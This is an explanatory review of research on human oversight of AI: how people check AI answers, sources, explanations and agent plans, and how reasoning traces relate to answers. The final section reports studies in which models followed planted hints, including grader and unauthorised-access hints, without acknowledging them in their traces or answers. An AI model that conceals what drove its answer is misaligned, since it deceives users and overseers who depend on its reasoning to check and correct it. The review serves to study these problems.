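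The best kind of information therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept the same habits with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would judge 95% of answers correctly with the explanation, 90% with the full article and 84% with passages. Out of 1,000 answers, people with the explanation would accept about 30 of the 50 wrong ones, and people with passages about 10. But people with passages would reject about 150 right answers, compared with fewer than 20 for people with the explanation. A lawyer checking evidence for a trial might still prefer passages, while someone compiling a long list of low-stakes facts probably wouldn't.

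The differences came mostly from answers about the threats, main finding and recommended actions, which drew on several parts of an article. Irons and colleagues call these answers "synthesised" and those about the location and technology "simple".

| | Simple answers | Synthesised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant differences | Full article better than explanation; its lead over passages not significant (p = 0.08) |
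| Acceptance | Higher with explanation than with passages | Highest with explanation, lowest with passages |

One article described a Scottish study of the capercaillie, a large grouse. A reader who sees a paragraph about Scotland can reject "Alberta, Canada" as the location. However, one of the wrong "recommended actions" combined feeding stations, which were similar to the real recommendation, with hunting restrictions and a public education campaign. A reader has to check each part of that answer, and three paragraphs may not cover them all. Irons and colleagues did this analysis after the main one and describe it as exploratory.

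### Gathering information and recommending a verdict

Irons and colleagues explain the results using older research on automation, which distinguishes tools that gather information from tools that make or recommend a decision. A tool that finds relevant paragraphs saves people the search, but they still have to compare the text with the answer. If the tool also recommends a verdict, people can skip that comparison. They then know less about the case and become complacent, so they are less able to notice a mistake or recover from it.

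The account is plausible, but this experiment is a weak test of it because the two kinds of support differed in more than whether they recommended a verdict. People given the explanation could not see the article, so some may have wanted to check the answer but had nothing to check it against.

The explanations were also biased towards acceptance. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but they actually used gpt-oss-20b again and instructed it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and they kept those objections. An AI with neutral instructions might have objected more often, and people would then probably have caught more mistakes. The 40% detection rate therefore applies more to one-sided justifications than to AI explanations in general.

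An earlier experiment separates the verdict from the evidence a little better. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Sixteen people saw only the claim, and the other four groups of 16 also saw one of the following:

- ten Wikipedia paragraphs, without any verdict from the AI
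- an explanation from GPT-3.5, including its verdict
- both the paragraphs and the explanation
- two GPT-3.5 explanations, one for the claim and one against it

| Correct judgements | Claim only | Passages | Explanation | Passages and explanation | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% | 73% |
| When the AI's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% | 56% |

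The AI was right about 78% of the claims. Overall, people were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and with the explanation (74%), but they took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and one minute with the explanation.

Adding the AI's verdict and explanation to the passages raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11 points when it was wrong, as the account from automation research predicts. The results for two-sided explanations also fit that account. These explanations were also written by AI but did not settle on a verdict, and when the AI was wrong, people did about as well with them as with passages. With 16 people per group, though, the 11-point drop is only about 1.4 standard errors.

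The small groups also weaken two of Si and colleagues' conclusions. Their introduction says that combining passages with the explanation significantly reduced over-reliance, but the improvement from 35% to 43% was not significant (p = 0.15). They also conclude that the combination has no advantage over passages alone. Weighting the two rows of the table by how often the AI was right gives about 77% for the combination and 73% for passages alone, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

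In their comments, people who overcame a wrong verdict with only the explanation most often said that the explanation contradicted itself (41%). When people also had the passages, they mostly used those instead (64%). Documents let people catch a mistake even when the AI's explanation is coherent.

In this experiment, people given only passages never saw the AI's answer, so they had no advice to resist. Irons and colleagues, who also compared passages with the full document, found that people can use passages to catch mistakes after seeing the AI's answer, but that they also reject some right answers. A typical chatbot differs from both experiments because it gives an answer with links that the user can ignore.

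### Links that people can ignore

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Each person answered three questions, then tried them again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources. In the first round, ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine.

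Over both rounds, people checked sources in 30 cases, and in four of these they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer. That share overstates how reliable checking was, because ChatGPT was right in many of the 30 cases. In seven cases, ChatGPT was wrong and people reached the right answer after checking, so checking was followed by success in roughly seven of the 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong. One person had asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square, and discovered from the sources that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size.

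Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an invented AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages, but they came from a separate AI search engine and were not the basis of Theta's answers.

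| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

With neither, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched people's own guesses.

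Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources by themselves lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, which is the best evidence here that links can reduce over-reliance. Kim and colleagues also conclude that sources increase reliance on right answers, but this is less certain because the 6-point rise is only about 1.7 standard errors and they do not list it among their significant effects. They did find a significant difference between the effects of sources on right and wrong answers.

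Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. The experiment offers some support for this. When Theta was right, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 71% of the time with neither feature and 28% of the time with an explanation. But the figure was 34% with sources alone, so sources gave people much of the same feeling of completeness. Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong.

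Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source, and people opened at least one in 26% of the cases where Theta provided them. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, 24% if they had sources but didn't open them, and 20% if there were no sources. Opening a source may not have caused the whole difference, because those who did may have been more careful or already doubtful.

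Even after opening a source, people gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given passages missed only 19% of wrong answers. The comparison is loose because the questions and the people differed, but part of the gap is probably because people who open a link still have to search a whole web page for the relevant line.

Adding an explanation to the sources increased acceptance of the AI's right answers by 6.5 percentage points and of its wrong answers by 8.7 points. Sources alone are therefore slightly better when the AI is right half the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates for right and wrong answers did not change, people would answer 74% of questions correctly with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone.

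### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues say in their introduction that contradictions also reduced over-reliance compared with giving no explanation. But the averages in their table imply that people accepted about 73% of wrong answers without an explanation, and this difference of about three percentage points is less than one standard error. Contradictions seem to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect without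 reducing over-reliance much further.

The contradictions arose naturally and on only three questions, so something else about those questions could also have affected the result. Still, anyone who compared the two population figures could have seen the Brazil mistake without opening a source. Participants in the experiment by Park and colleagues had to say whether the reasoning contained an error, but Theta's users were only trying to answer a question, which is closer to how people normally read an AI's answer.

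### How often do people open sources when nobody asks them to?

Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had hardly opened the supporting information, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. This was sensible for comparing the three kinds of support, but it means their results describe people who looked at the evidence. Records of ordinary browsing suggest that such people may be unusual.

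*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, the summary Google places on some results pages. When there was an overview, people clicked a source cited in it on about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

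The 1% figure is approximate. Chapekis and colleagues collected the overviews in April 2025, but the searches took place in March, so some people may have seen different sources. They also counted only the first three links in each overview, and both choices could have caused them to miss clicks. They could also have counted too many. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier account of the same data, a click on a link that appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results was counted as a click on the overview. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the great majority of visits would not have led to a cited source.

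Google is also more likely to show an overview for longer queries and questions, so searches with overviews differ from those without. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for this and still found fewer clicks on results, but they could not show that the overviews were the cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026) could test for a causal effect in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* because they ran a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 people who installed a browser extension, which hid the overviews for some of them and moved the other results up to fill the space.

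On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 clicked by people whose overviews were hidden. Agarwal (2026) put the reduction at 39.8% in a later summary of the experiment. Hiding the overviews did not change how satisfied people were with their searches. It also did not change how often they searched, so people who saw overviews visited fewer of the pages that could have confirmed or contradicted the overviews' claims.

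Other settings produced much higher rates:

| Setting | How often people opened a source |
|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Students judging the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers | About 12% |
| Searches on the *Washington Post* website with an AI answer | About 14% of searches |
| Online experiment with Theta | 26% of answers with sources |
| Thinking aloud while using ChatGPT | 64% of cases with sources |

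The newspaper figure comes from *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers in late 2024. Readers of a newspaper's website have usually come to read articles, so opening one may have nothing to do with checking the AI. Lee and colleagues also counted any AI-cited article a reader opened, even through the ordinary results below the answer. Despite these clicks, people with AI answers read 18% fewer articles per search than people with ordinary results.

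*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) studied 12 undergraduates using nine chat systems. Students hovered over and clicked references at the highest rates with ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so if these rates are shares of all references, students may have opened about one source per answer. These low rates are more surprising because the students had instructions to evaluate the answers. Ouyang and Narechania see a "trust gap" because satisfaction was still high, mostly above 4 out of 5. That conclusion goes too far, since a student may be satisfied with an answer they already know to be right.

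The highest rate, 64%, comes from people who were thinking aloud in front of a researcher. Kim and colleagues had also suggested that participants ask for sources in the second round. Such sessions show what people can do with sources, but people would use them much less often on their own.

A click is also an imperfect sign of checking. Someone who asks Google for a shop's opening hours may reasonably accept the answer without clicking, and someone who opens a source may just want to read more. The logs do not record whether the AI's answer was right or how much was at stake, so we can't tell from them how often people skipped a check they should have made. They do show that designers can't assume people will see evidence behind a link. Suppose 26% of people open the evidence, as with Theta, and then catch 81% of wrong answers, as they did with passages. If everyone else catches none, people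 would catch only 21% of wrong answers overall.

### When the passages leave out the deciding fact

People who do read the passages may find that the fact they need isn't there. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, some of it for 11.5%, and none for 7%.

GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 80% of claims when the retrieved passages contained complete evidence and 68% when they didn't. The people checking its verdicts were also less accurate when evidence was missing, by a large margin in both groups that saw the passages. GPT-3.5 had based its explanations on the same passages, so reading the passages gave people no independent check on it.

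Some claims, such as those containing "only", "never" or "all", are hard to settle with excerpts even when the search works well, because they require a source that covers the whole subject. One of the claims was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. A paragraph about Voyager 2's visit shows that one spacecraft went there, but not that no other did. A list of Neptune's moons would settle the second part.

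People handle incomplete evidence in different ways. One participant judging the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times found mentions of only a couple of tours, but decided that the claim was true. This overrode the AI, which had correctly said that the evidence did not support the claim. When people who had both passages and an explanation rejected a correct verdict, 29% of their reasons involved insufficient evidence and 38% involved misreading the evidence.

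In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given passages seem instead to have rejected answers that they couldn't fully confirm. They rejected about 16% of right answers, compared with 9% for people given the full article, and were especially unlikely to accept synthesised answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected answers for lack of confirmation, but call this speculation because they did not record whether each set of passages was sufficient. The claim about Adrian Haynes in the fact-checking experiment is a clearer example, because its documents did lack evidence for one sub-fact.

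If an AI's answer lists three threats to an animal and the retrieved passages mention only two, the reader can't tell whether the AI invented the third or the search missed it. Asking people to rate each document's usefulness, as He et al. did, would not supply the missing passage.

The full article can resolve the doubt, but in the experiment by Irons and colleagues it added about 13 seconds per correct judgement. They recommend passages for simple answers and the whole source for complex ones, and suggest that systems offer several kinds of support together. Each participant had only one kind, so the experiment could not test whether people would open the full article when the passages were not enough. Judging by the browsing data, many probably would not, unless the system told them that something was missing.

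## Does requiring people to check each step improve their reliance?

Designs that make people stop and think usually reduce over-reliance on AI, but they often lead people to reject more of its good advice too. Checking also takes time and gives people a chance to introduce errors into work that was correct. In an experiment with an AI agent, people who could edit its plan and approve each of its actions got the right outcome 56% of the time, compared with 54% for people who could do neither.

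Some of the effects behind that small difference were larger. People could repair a missing step only by editing the plan, but editing made good plans worse. Approving actions clearly helped on one task, where the agent carried out a good plan badly.

### When is a check worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable flaw in how people think. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer, though not always consciously, and accept the AI's advice when checking takes too much effort.

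Explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance, possibly because checking them can take about as much effort as doing the task without the AI. Reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading-comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. If an AI justifies its calorie estimate for a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list is about as hard as guessing the total.

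Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI:

- Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones.
- In two experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to understand.
- Over-reliance fell when a right answer paid more.
- People put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

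Mazes suit this theory well because, as Fok and Weld pointed out, a person can check a path in seconds. Few steps in a fact-check are that quick to verify, because people have to read documents.

Checking an AI's steps saves time only if the checks take less time than fixing the errors they prevent. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its steps wrong, and a user who checks each step catches 80% of the errors but also overturns 5% of the right answers. Over 1,000 steps, checking removes 80 errors and adds 45, leaving 35 fewer errors overall. If each wrong step takes 20 minutes to fix later, checking saves 700 minutes of repairs, or 42 seconds per step. The average check therefore has to take less than 42 seconds to be worthwhile.

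In general, checking a step pays when

L × [p × d − (1 − p) × f] > t

where L is the time lost to a wrong step, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the share of errors the user catches, f is the share of right answers the user overturns, and t is the time the check takes. If a wrong step costs an hour instead of 20 minutes, even a two-minute check is worthwhile. But if the AI is wrong less than about 6% of the time, this user adds more errors than they remove, and checking does harm even if it takes no time at all.

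The same calculation suggests why paid participants might not check carefully. In the fact-checking experiment, a correct decision earned 5p, so a check that raised the chance of a correct decision by 3.5 percentage points would have earned a participant less than 0.2p on average.

### Making people think before they accept advice

If people skip checks because they take effort, designers can make the checks harder to skip. Cognitive forcing designs do this by making people think before they accept a system's advice, for instance by making them wait or asking for their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs on nutrition decisions and found significantly less over-reliance than with ordinary explanations.

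According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people accept less of the AI's correct advice, and people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may be least helpful to those who are disinclined to check.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of prompting people to think in an experiment with 400 participants. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in each of two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. A control group saw the advice unchanged.

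| Change to the advice | Main result |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer encouraging people to verify the answer | More appropriate reliance on the logic questions, but not on the jars |
| Highlighting of words the model was unsure about | Smallest effect on reliance, and a worse impression of the advice |
| Advice that led towards an answer without stating it | Better self-reliance on both tasks, but much more time spent |

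Over-reliance fell, but mostly because people relied on the AI less overall. In some cases, people's confidence also rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice, so the extra thought didn't reliably help them recognize when they were right.

The control group had also answered alone first, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. The experiment therefore measures what a further prompt adds, not how the whole procedure compares with simply giving people an answer. The evidence for the disclaimer's success also comes from only two logic questions. A disclaimer probably wouldn't work so well in general, because Blanchard and colleagues report that a standard notice saying ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnoses. They found more promising results when people learned where an AI tends to fail, which would also help people know which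 steps to check.

A system could slow people down only when they trust it too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people rated their trust in an AI after each of 30 problems. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

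Forcing people to pause when their trust was high reduced over-reliance, but pauses did not reduce under-reliance. This makes sense, since people who doubt good advice need a reason to accept it rather than more time. Giving people arguments for the advice when their trust was low did reduce under-reliance.

A real system would struggle to time these pauses. Srinivasan and Thomason knew when trust was high because participants reported it, and they could not predict it accurately from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which rarely happens when people ask an AI for help.

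A required check can also be too much work to do well, as may have happened to the people who had to rate every document in the fact-checking experiment.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own answer first is the most common form of cognitive forcing. According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), this was one of the designs that reduced over-reliance in the nutrition experiment. The re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed had a similar result.

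However, the more recent *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that deciding first reduced over-reliance. It compared people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately with people who had to decide before seeing it. The result doesn't rule out an effect, but it is a reason not to assume that deciding first protects people from bad advice.

The effect of explanations on people's stated trust depended on both whether they had decided first and how much they knew about the subject. An explanation that raises trust in an experiment where people decide first might therefore not raise it in a chatbot that answers straight away.

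A first decision may help only when people have something to base it on. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read AI summaries of product reviews as well as reviews by other users. The summaries influenced them most when they came first, and often didn't change their opinions when they came after the reviews. People who read the reviews first already had evidence when they saw the AI's view, whereas someone who guesses the answer to an unfamiliar question has only a guess to compare with it.

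Some researchers would prevent over-reliance by never showing people the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combines independent judgements from a person and an AI, and reports that this raises accuracy. However, this approach also prevents the person from using the AI's evidence.

### Editing an agent's plan and approving its actions

An AI agent that books flights or moves money gives people two obvious places to step in. They can change its plan before it starts, which is involvement at the global level, or check each action before it happens, which is involvement at the local level. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested both with 248 people. (Gaole He also led the fact-checking experiment.)

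The agent used GPT-3.5 and worked in a simulation. It wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action, such as setting an alarm. Some people had to accept the plan, while others could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. During execution, some people had to accept whatever the agent did. Others saw each action in advance and could approve it, give feedback, or choose a different action themselves. Combining the two planning conditions with the two execution conditions produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

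Everyone did the same six tasks. The agent's plans were flawed for the first three and correct for the other three. He and colleagues scored each plan from 1 to 5. The ranges in the next table cover the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Quality of the agent's plan | Quality after editing | Right outcome: neither | Approving only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
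| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency task required two transactions, but the plan put both in one step. The agent could do only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Approving actions couldn't fix this because people could not add a step once execution had begun. People who could edit the plan could have fixed it by splitting the step in two, but about seven in eight still ended up with the wrong outcome.

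On the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could catch this only by comparing the choice with the task description during execution. Approving actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most people who could have corrected the choice still failed. This was the only task on which approval significantly affected the outcome.

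Editing significantly lowered plan quality on the alarm task, where the agent's plan was already perfect and changes could not improve it. Editing also lowered the quality of the correct plans for the flights and the trip, and of the flawed plan for the TV repair. Only the currency plan improved.

He and colleagues conclude that approving actions brings more consistent benefits than editing plans, but the results for unedited plans don't fit that conclusion well. With those plans, approval helped only on the trip task, and accuracy was two to seven percentage points lower with approval on four others.

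Having people approve actions seems to have helped mainly after they had edited the plan, when it raised average accuracy from 47% to 56%. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that gain is almost three standard errors. Some of it may have come from people fixing problems their own edits had caused. On the alarm task, approval raised accuracy after editing from 75% to 82%. But when He and colleagues excluded plans that editing had made worse, people who approved actions did slightly worse than people who didn't (88% against 94%).

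Doing both took more time, and He and colleagues paid this group for ten minutes beyond the expected 30. The group's lead over people who could do neither was about two points, or roughly one more correct outcome for every eight people. The data can't establish that this difference is real. If it is, each additional correct outcome took about 80 minutes of extra work, which could be worthwhile for a large payment but not for an alarm.

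### Did involvement improve trust?

He et al. predicted that involvement at either stage would improve people's performance and calibrate their trust better, so that they trusted good plans and outcomes and distrusted bad ones. The results supported none of their four predictions.

After the planning stage, people said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. Calibrated trust averaged 50% or 51% in all four groups. Since half of the agent's plans scored 5, trusting every plan would also have given 50%. On the TV repair, at most 10% of any group had calibrated trust, so nearly everyone trusted a flawed plan.

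This measure makes people look more gullible than they were, because it tests how well they recognised a flawless plan rather than how well they predicted whether the agent would succeed. The credit card plan scored only 3, so trusting it counted as a mistake. But that trust was reasonable, since the agent still reached the right outcome for 78% of people who couldn't intervene. Trusting the plan for Japan counted as good judgement, even though it led to the wrong outcome 94% of the time without intervention.

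Calibrated trust in the outcome was 64% to 66% in all four groups. Trust in the agent, measured by questionnaire, did not differ significantly either.

Editing plans made people less confident in the plan, and approving actions made them less confident in the execution. Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Some people avoided the work. One wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

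The agent got about a third of tasks wrong (235 of 717) even when the plan was good, with a score of 5. Nearly all of these failures came from wrong details in an action, such as a date or an amount, or from the agent failing to produce a valid action, so someone who checked only the plan would have missed them.

Current agents make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, so requiring an edit is riskier, for the same reason that checking did harm in the earlier calculation when the AI was seldom wrong. People might edit less if the agent's plans were better, but people here changed even plans that needed no changes.

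### When should people check an agent's work?

People who check an agent's work also have to decide when to check it. Wu and colleagues point out that frequent confirmation interrupts the work, while waiting until the end lets errors build up. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) turns this trade-off into a calculation.

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents. People usually looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Zhou and colleagues' method estimates how long each of these stages takes and how likely the agent is to make a mistake at each step. It then picks the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time.

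One of their test tasks was online shopping with eight steps. They assumed that the agent would get each step right 87.5% of the time, so it would complete all eight without an error 34% of the time (0.875⁸). Each step took 20 seconds to redo. If the agent makes a mistake at step 1 and the user notices only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, taking 160 seconds. With a check after step 4, the agent redoes only four steps, which saves 80 seconds minus the time spent checking. If the mistake happens at step 8, the check after step 4 saves no time.

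In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, well-timed checks along the way cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Four in five people preferred the checks along the way.

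The 13.5% saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because it appears to come only from runs that contained an error. Extra checks only add time when a run has no errors, and even by Zhou and colleagues' own estimates, about a third of runs would have no errors. They also didn't test confirming every step, so the experiment can't show how much worse that would be.

The calculation assumes that people recognise an error when they look. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 runs. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as an error, since a slightly more expensive hotel might have better transport links. Good timing reduces the work of fixing an error once someone has noticed it, but it doesn't make a misleading step obvious.

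In practice, people who work with agents seem to do little checking while the agent works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent, and did most of their checking afterwards.

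Their choices fit the cost-benefit account. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Many looked for checks that took less effort, such as seeing whether the code passed its tests or skimming the agent's summary.

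Several developers also judged the agent's work by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. This saves a lot of reading, but it can miss failures like those in the agent experiment. When developers found a mistake and asked the agent to fix it, they often felt they had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed something else.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could skip live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks. Splitting the work up let them review each piece before a mistake in it could spread to the rest. With longer tasks, many more steps would build on an early mistake before the review at the end.

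## What if the steps or sources shown did not produce the answer?

An AI's steps and sources can look sound even when they did not lead to its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints for 12 reasoning models. In about 30% of the cases where a hint changed a model's answer, the trace did not acknowledge the hint. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found that six small models gave 1% to 16% of checkable values from memory when the retrieved passages stated something else. Most of these answers still included a citation.

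Researchers call steps or sources faithful to the degree that they produced the answer. Readers can seldom judge faithfulness from the text. They can still use an unfaithful step or source to check the current answer, but it is of little use for predicting how the system will behave next time.

### Steps that run, steps that a model narrates, and sources added later

The fact-checking system ProgramFC runs the steps it displays, so changing one label on the GATS claim from "true" to "false" changes the verdict. In Faithful CoT, a similar method designed by Lyu and colleagues (2023), a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it. Young notes that this doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into a program.

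The program guarantees only how the labels combine. The model that labelled each sub-fact was given three documents, but it could also draw on its training. It may have relied on its training for the fact that GATS is a treaty, without using the documents. A user who reads them would then be checking the label against evidence that the model did not use.

A reasoning trace is a model's account of its steps. The model writes it before the answer, so it can influence the answer, but the answer does not have to follow from it. A summary of the trace may also leave out the part that influenced the answer.

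An explanation or citation added after the answer cannot have influenced it. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes citations that a model writes as part of its answer from citations that a separate process matches to a finished answer. Citations that a model writes itself are its account of where the answer came from, and they may not name the sources that produced it.

| What the user sees | If it checks out | If it is wrong |
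|---|---|---|
| Executed step | The answer follows, provided that the plan and all the other steps are right | The mistake fed into the answer, and rerunning the program with a correction shows whether it mattered |
| Narrated step | The argument may support the answer, but the model may have reached it another way | The argument fails, but the answer may still be right |
| Explanation or citation added later | It supports the answer but does not show how the system reached it | It does not support the answer, but another source might |

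### Do traces acknowledge what changed the answer?

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that language models could follow a bias in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by an expert, and write step-by-step reasoning that never mentioned it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

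Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to that answer, and the five hints that added text yielded 10,276 such switches. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other AI judges.

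| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
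| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor. The keyword search accepted any trace that mentioned what the professor believed, but a model can mention the professor and then give other reasons for its answer. The mention alone may still be enough to make a reader suspicious.

The rate at which models acknowledged hints, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. The rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the 39% it scored in an earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed.

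Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. The sixth hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "earlier conversation" hint also happened by chance, the models had nothing to acknowledge in those cases. The acknowledgment rate for the remaining switches would then be about 50%, compared with 35.5% for all 650.

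People who see only the final answer get much less warning. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt told the models to choose exactly one option, so short final answers may have left out the hint along with the rest of the reasoning.

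### Which steps change the answer?

A trace can mention every outside influence and still be full of steps that made no difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step in solutions to mathematical problems. They cut the solution off at each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They call the effect of a step its advantage:

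Advantage = chance of the original answer with the step − chance without it

In one geometry solution, the model twice said it would look for a mistake. The first statement had no effect. The second, which uncovered a sign error, raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look similar, and AI judges that read the text did poorly at identifying the steps that affected the answer. Du and colleagues did not test human readers.

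A step can have zero advantage and still be necessary. If the model does the same multiplication in every attempt, its chance of success before writing that step already takes the multiplication into account. For the same reason, one of the paper's conclusions is too strong. Larger models and models in reasoning mode more often had a high chance of success from the first step, and Du and colleagues conclude that these models had effectively solved the problem before starting. But the model still wrote out its reasoning in each of the 50 attempts, so it may just have been good at working the problem out.

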